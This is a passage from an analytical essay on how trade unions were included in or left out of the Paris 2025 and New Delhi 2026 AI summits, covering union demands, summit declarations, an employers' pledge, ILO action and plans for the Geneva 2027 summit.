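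Unions disagreed more about what would give workers power over the technology. The ETUC had a speaker at the ministry and also sent Macron an open letter on the summit's opening day, which Davies reported for Euronews in *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit*. The ETUC argued that any good AI did for workers "will be annulled if AI is monopolised by a handful of tech companies". It asked governments to regulate AI at work, to enforce competition law, including by breaking up the largest companies, and to give unions better representation at future AI summits and similar meetings. Hoffman's and Manzi's speeches lacked this emphasis on competition, which matters because bargaining with an employer does little about a monopoly two steps up the supply chain.

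The CGT went further on representation. In a statement dated 11 February, it called for international action on AI, notably through the ILO, to create a tripartite system of governance that includes unions (CGT, 2025). This comes close to demanding a standing role, and is much more specific than the "equal seat at the table" in the Bletchley letter.

A third meeting, an official side event on 10 February, brought unions and employers together at the CESE. The CESE held it with its European Union equivalent, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC). Both sides wanted humans to stay in control of AI systems, but they disagreed about whether new rules were needed. The EESC's opinion on "pro-worker AI" called for rules to close gaps in the protection of workers, while a member of the employers' group presented a counter-opinion that existing European law was enough.

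Three weeks later, in early March, the ETUC's executive committee adopted *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025), a resolution that repeats a 2022 call for a European directive on algorithms at work. The directive would require employers to involve unions in decisions about AI and allow for negotiated solutions, an aim it would share with the TUC bill's duty to consult. Workers and their representatives could "challenge and overturn" decisions made by AI. On supply chains, the ETUC asked the EU to keep companies liable under its corporate due diligence law, because data labellers and content moderators face low pay, excessive monitoring and distressing material in Europe as well as in poorer countries.

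The resolution also condemned the European Commission for announcing, the day after the summit ended, that it would withdraw a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The resolution does not mention the summit, and the ETUC addressed its demands to the EU institutions, which can make law.

### The Paris Statement

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the summit's main text, according to Business Standard (2025). Britain and the United States refused to sign, so the TUC and the AFL-CIO could not hold their own governments to anything in it.

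The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy circulated to member states before the summit, has two passages on work. One lists, among six priorities, encouraging AI that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets". In the other, governments recognise a need for more shared knowledge about AI's effects on jobs, through a network of observatories that monitor those effects. They want this knowledge so they can anticipate what AI will mean for workplaces and training, and use AI to help raise productivity, develop skills and improve "working conditions and social dialogue".

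This was the first main summit text to mention social dialogue. Unions had asked for social dialogue to decide how employers use AI, but the governments listed it among the things that AI should improve. They promised no consultation and did not use the words "workers" or "trade unions". Officials had settled the wording on work by 7 February, three days before Hoffman and Manzi spoke, so unions could only have influenced it through the preparatory group.

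### The employers' pledge

Companies promised more than governments did. UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) reports that more than 70 employers signed a pledge at the summit on trustworthy AI in the world of work. The full text, the French Labour Ministry's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), begins by quoting the summit's declaration. The quotation apparently comes from an earlier draft, because it includes an aim to "promote social justice" that is missing from the version of 7 February.

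The signatories made six commitments, on social dialogue, training, health and safety, discrimination, privacy, and sharing the benefits of AI. Under the first, they agreed to promote dialogue with worker representatives when they adopt, deploy and assess AI systems, "including through collective bargaining". They also agreed to help unions build expertise on AI. As part of sharing the benefits, they agreed to require AI providers to respect global standards for everyone in the data supply chain, including living wages, safe workplaces and fundamental labour rights. This covers much of what Kgomo had asked for. It is also more specific than the commitment on bargaining, which sets no minimum consultation period and does not oblige companies to seek agreement.

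KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* announced that the firm had signed alongside 29 members of the business network Impact AI. It summarised the sixth commitment as "productivity and inclusion" and left out supply chains.

Nothing enforces the pledge, and the companies agreed to monitor themselves. An international working group would propose "a limited list of indicators" by September 2025, and the companies' self-assessments "can be consolidated" for presentation at the 2026 G7 summit in France. The text does not give unions a seat in the working group or workers a way to complain if an employer breaks the pledge. Hoffman praised the first signatories but said the pledge was "not a replacement for regulation".

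There is little evidence about what followed. *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, a report from the Canadian research centre CIRANO, found that companies already publish some suitable figures, for example on training and on health and safety, but found critical gaps in measuring the risks and opportunities of AI. It proposed a Franco-Canadian project to develop voluntary indicators. No consolidated results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

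In December 2025, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025), which Kgomo co-wrote, still described African moderators and data labellers as working in precarious conditions. This finding does not show whether any particular signatory broke its promise, which would be hard to establish without published indicators.

The labour ministry held an anniversary conference on 11 February 2026. In 2025 it had set aside half an hour for statements in support of the pledge. The programme for the second conference, the French Labour Ministry's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), includes a session on responsible AI in companies but does not name the pledge. The ITUC, UNI, the ETUC and the same five French confederations all had speakers at the second conference. In a release the next day, *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France*, Force Ouvrière (FO) asked in the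 headline whether there would be "action at last", and repeated its demand for a national law and a European directive.

### Paris on the four tests

Paris was the first summit to pass the invitation test. It also passed the platform test because Hoffman spoke on the main stage, although most of the other union speakers were at the ministry. The EESC recorded union leaders among the participants in a summit workshop on workers and robots.

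The governments referred to social dialogue, which implies unions, but avoided naming them. The document that does name unions is a voluntary promise by companies.

Unions may have helped to prepare the strand on work, which would be more than they had managed before, but there is no sign that they helped to draft the Statement or gained a standing role. The observatories were the part of the Paris agenda on work most likely to last. When the ministry reviewed the observatories' first year in February 2026, the speakers in that session came from governments, research bodies, the ILO and the OECD, while unions spoke in other sessions.

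## New Delhi, 2026, and the months since

India hosted the fourth summit, the India AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was by far the largest of the four. The government invited more than 100 countries, and NewsX (2026) put the number of visitors at over 500,000, many of whom presumably came for the accompanying technology exhibition. The programme had more than 500 sessions, which gave the organisers ample room for unions. Speakers mainly discussed how AI could help countries develop, for example in health, farming and education. One of the seven official themes was "human capital", which in practice meant skills.

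### The sessions on work

The Indian government made its case on the first day in a panel on employability, skills and the labour market. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Kicks Off* (2026) names three speakers: Ajoy Sharma, a senior official at the labour ministry; Kartik Narayan, chief executive of the jobs platform Apna; and Kusum Aggarwal, who spoke about education.

Sharma rejected the idea that AI will eliminate jobs. He argued that it can strengthen employment by matching people to vacancies, helping them learn new skills, and letting the government plan ahead. His ministry was adapting its job portal, its register of informal workers and the national pension fund's systems to take account of people's skills, including whether they can use AI tools. It was also adding regional languages and would soon open data from the register to private companies. Narayan agreed and said AI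 should give young people in villages the same opportunities as urban graduates.

This is a good argument about finding work, but it has little bearing on keeping it. Better matching helps only if there are vacancies, and it does nothing for someone whose employer wants software to set her targets or choose whom to dismiss. In the reported discussion, nobody on the panel asked whether the workers on the register would have any say over which companies saw their data. Aggarwal did call for mandatory impact assessments, but only for AI in education. The TUC bill would require something similar of employers.

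The next day's session on labour market data was less reassuring. According to the official notice, NeGD's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* (2026), early trends suggested pressure on the employment of younger workers in jobs more exposed to AI. Live News Goa's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* (2026) adds that the panellists thought a lack of comparable data across countries was holding governments back. NewKerala's *AI Era Demands Skills & Social Protection for Job Market Resilience* (2026) reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said preparing for AI took "more than reskilling and upskilling" and also required strong social protection.

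On the last day, a panel from industry, government and development organisations discussed India's informal workforce. Digital Watch's *Building Inclusive Societies with AI* (2026) records that Romal Shetty identified five obstacles these workers face, including unsteady demand, late or unfair payment and poor access to social protection. Arundhati Bhattacharya proposed a nationwide digital marketplace that would show workers' credentials and match workers with local jobs. That might help with demand, but workers whose clients refuse to pay need someone to enforce the debt, as unions ordinarily do.

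Another panel came closer to a debate between opposing interests. Digital Watch's *AI for Social Empowerment* describes it as contrasting the views of the technology industry, labour researchers and policy experts, partly to find ways of protecting workers.

No trade unionist appears in the published accounts of these four sessions, and there is no sign of a union in the working groups that prepared the themes. Unions may still have taken part, because the accounts do not name every speaker, the four sessions were a tiny part of the programme, and a union could have held an unreported side event. On this evidence New Delhi fails the invitation and platform tests, but this finding is much less certain than the one for Bletchley, where the government published its guest list.

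### A strike four days before

Indian unions were in open conflict with the government at the time. On 12 February they held a nationwide strike against new labour codes that had taken effect the previous November. Nandita Haksar, in an opinion piece for Scroll.in (2026), says that thousands marched in anger at the weakening of their rights to form unions and bargain collectively. The government defends the codes by saying that they replace 29 older laws with four and extend social security to gig workers.

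Haksar connects the strike to AI, although the strike was not about AI. She writes that companies had told the government they could adopt new technologies only if they were free to hire and fire. She also says platforms can log gig workers out of their jobs using ratings and reviews that only the managers control, and that the workers have no right to challenge the decision. She argues that the government weakened workers' legal protection just as employers were gaining stronger tools for managing them. Her reading of the codes is partisan, but she identifies a gap in Sharma's case, since he spoke about AI and employment without discussing employment rights.

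Haksar also complained that the summit had only one session on employability, where almost all the speakers told workers to improve their skills. There were several sessions on work, and Thigo, for example, asked for more than training. Haksar is more accurate about the general emphasis on skills.

The unions that went on strike and the unions of gig and technology workers do not seem to have issued any widely reported statement on the summit itself, perhaps because they had more urgent concerns. Haksar reports that shortly before the summit opened, India's chief justice said unions and their leaders were "largely responsible" for slowing the country's industrial growth.

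Unions did speak about technology in the following months. Indian unions in IndustriALL, the international federation for mining, energy and manufacturing, met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 March. IndustriALL's *Indian unions unite around organizing and Just Transition* (2026) reports that they complained of weakening labour protections and the "systematic exclusion of workers from decision-making", and warned that rapid technological change could deepen inequality.

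In June, Bojji Surendran of the Bharatiya Mazdoor Sangh (BMS), one of India's largest union federations, raised the challenges of AI in a speech to the ILO's annual conference, as Organiser's *Innovation must serve humanity and create inclusive growth for all* (2026) reported. He also praised India's record on social security. The BMS belongs to the same Hindu nationalist movement as the ruling party, so the government could have put a union leader on the summit's programme without inviting an opponent.

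### What the programme left out

The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research and campaign organisation, made the fullest criticism on workers' behalf. Its *India AI Summit* (2026), published three days after the summit, lists job losses in the formal and informal economies and poor conditions in data supply chains among the issues that were "either marginal or absent". "Absent" is too strong for the informal economy, given the session on the last day.

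The institute focused more on particular groups of workers than the speakers on skills did. It said that discussions of automation pay less attention to call centre staff, transport workers and migrants than to white-collar professionals, and that informal workers have very little access to retraining. On digital platforms, the same algorithm may assign a gig worker's tasks, monitor how she does them and then "deactivate" her. The institute also pointed to hiring software that penalises non-native speakers and people with career gaps, mostly women who had taken time out for caregiving.

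The IHRB wanted companies to have binding duties to assess and remedy such harms, under independent oversight. It welcomed the guidance on responsible AI that the OECD issued during the summit. The IHRB did not mention unions. Its proposals could in principle work without them, though an employer that investigates itself is more likely to find a problem if its staff can report it safely.

Data workers also appeared in a campaign around the summit. *Reframing Impact* (2026), by the American AI Now Institute, described the value of setting data workers' experiences against abstract ideas of the "future of work". Sonia Kgomo had made much the same contrast in Paris, where she had union backing.

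### The declaration

Governments adopted the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact at the end of the summit. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gave the first count of endorsements as 86 countries and two international organisations. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The endorsers included Britain and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris Statement.

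The text, which NewsX printed in full, has a section on human capital. In it the governments support AI skills, public awareness, the training of officials and better vocational education. They then "take note of" voluntary principles for reskilling and a playbook on developing the AI workforce. There is nothing about how employers should use AI, and the declaration is weaker on work than the Paris Statement in almost every respect:

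| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | AI should shape them "positively" | Not mentioned |
| Working conditions | AI should help to improve them | Not mentioned |
| Social dialogue | AI should help to improve it | Not mentioned |
| Skills | One of several aims for AI at work | The main subject of a section |
| Workers or trade unions | Not named | Not named |
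| Follow-up on work | A network of observatories | Voluntary principles and a playbook |

The New Delhi text therefore leaves unions out more clearly than the Paris text, which at least implied them by referring to social dialogue. The governments promised "multistakeholder engagement" without saying who the stakeholders were. They acknowledged the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security but did not mention civil society, a category that could have included unions in the earlier texts.

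India may have attracted many signatories partly by asking little of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and the governments stress respect for national sovereignty. The British and American governments had now endorsed a summit text, but it contained no commitment on workers' rights that the TUC and the AFL-CIO could use.

### The International Labour Organization

*Mann ki Baat* (2026), from the Indian government's Central Bureau of Communication, describes an "Equitable AI Transition Playbook" prepared for the summit in partnership with the ILO as a guide for countries on protecting workers' rights while industries adopt AI. This goes further than the declaration, in which governments said nothing about rights. The document may or may not be the same as the workforce playbook in the declaration. The ILO's involvement does not show that unions helped to write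 it, since ILO staff can give technical advice without putting the result to the organisation's worker and employer delegates.

The ILO returned to the subject on 2 March in a webinar under the Global Coalition for Social Justice, an alliance it had set up to promote fairer economies. UN Web TV's *AI and the world of work* describes an hour-long event on developments in New Delhi and the steps taken since Paris. The organisers wanted governments, employers' and workers' organisations to exchange ideas about decent work, so unions had a recognised place in the discussion. But the webinar took place after the summit, and there is no sign that its conclusions had to go to the next summit's hosts.

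The network of observatories from the Paris summit, which the ILO leads with France and the OECD, also survived. It partly addresses the complaint about data that panellists made in New Delhi, but it gives unions no vote on what governments do with the evidence.

Unions achieved more through the ILO's procedures. By July 2026 the organisation had adopted Convention 193, on platform work, according to an outcome document from the WSIS Forum (2026), a United Nations meeting on the information society. The ITUC was pressing for such a binding convention at the time of the Paris summit. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it and covers platform workers, not everyone whose employer uses AI. Even so, it is a treaty, which none of the AI summits has produced, and worker delegates had a vote on it.

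ILO delegates also adopted non-binding conclusions on AI, which were due to go before the organisation's Governing Body in November 2026. Workers' representatives hold a quarter of the seats on that body. Kan Matsuzaki, assistant general secretary of IndustriALL, called the conclusions "a very important step" because many countries had little or no regulation of AI. The federation expected the conclusions to let unions keep pressing for rules that put workers at the centre.

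Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's head, told its conference in June that workers everywhere must share in AI's productivity gains, including through better wages and stronger protections. Dawn's *Gains generated by AI must benefit workers, says UN* also reported that most economic institutions had so far found only minor effects on employment. Houngbo's point holds however many jobs are lost, because a firm can keep all its staff and still give them none of the gains.

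### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would be the host city. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the event. The government says sponsors' money will not influence the agenda.

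*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists governments, international organisations, academia, the private sector and civil society as participants, but does not name unions. Unions could take part in the "Road to Geneva", a series of preparatory events and consultations open to civil society, though Switzerland has not announced a reserved place for them.

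No union was represented at an early consultation on Switzerland's AI summit. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) names 42 participants at the roundtable on 1 April, including two Swiss officials working on the summit and people from Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and the telecoms company Swisscom. The participants considered the future of work important but "still relatively immature" as a policy area, even though unions and employers have been negotiating over technology for generations. The report recommended making changes to knowledge work a visible theme of the summit and urged the organisers to be open about how they choose participants.

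Civil society groups were also considering how to organise participation in 2027. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop where participants discussed how to fund this participation and how to hold governments to their commitments. It lists civil society, researchers, companies and governments among those present, but again not unions.

The Swiss media and communications union syndicom (2026) cited a study of contact centres in which half of respondents said the growing pressure to perform and adapt was a burden. In September it called for strong participation rights for employees, staff representatives and unions when employers introduce AI. These demands concern the workplace rather than the summit, but unions could easily base a contribution to the preparatory events on them.

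The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries, called for processes that truly involve all stakeholders and said the United Nations should set an example. Unions do not appear to have had a formal role in these talks. Governments can give unions a larger role at home, as South Korea did by giving them places on a consultation body, but those places do not entitle unions to attend international summits.

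The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva, in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). Emirati law does not allow trade unions, so the host will have no national federation to invite.

### The ITUC and OpenAI

On 2 November 2026, LabourStart's union news service *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions* carried the ITUC's announcement that it had added OpenAI, the French conglomerate Bolloré and the investment firm Apollo to its list of corporations undermining democracy.

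According to the ITUC's *Corporate Underminers Of Democracy* (2024), the list includes companies that the confederation regards as emblematic of corporate power because they profit from, for example, violating union rights or monopolising media and technology. The ITUC draws up the list from public research, in consultation with other union federations and allies. The Guardian Nigeria's *ITUC urges global labour movement to resist neoliberal forces* reported that Luc Triangle, the ITUC's general secretary, has since spoken of a "billionaire coup against democracy", in which he includes technology elites and the far right.

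The listing has no legal force, and a company does not lose its place at a summit because unions object to it. But the tone is very different from that in Paris, where Eric Manzi called unions crucial to managing a change he considered inevitable and asked that nobody use AI to undermine the right to organise. Two days after the OpenAI announcement, LabourStart linked to a Computer Weekly report that Amazon was using an AI-powered "risk" system to track union activity around the world.
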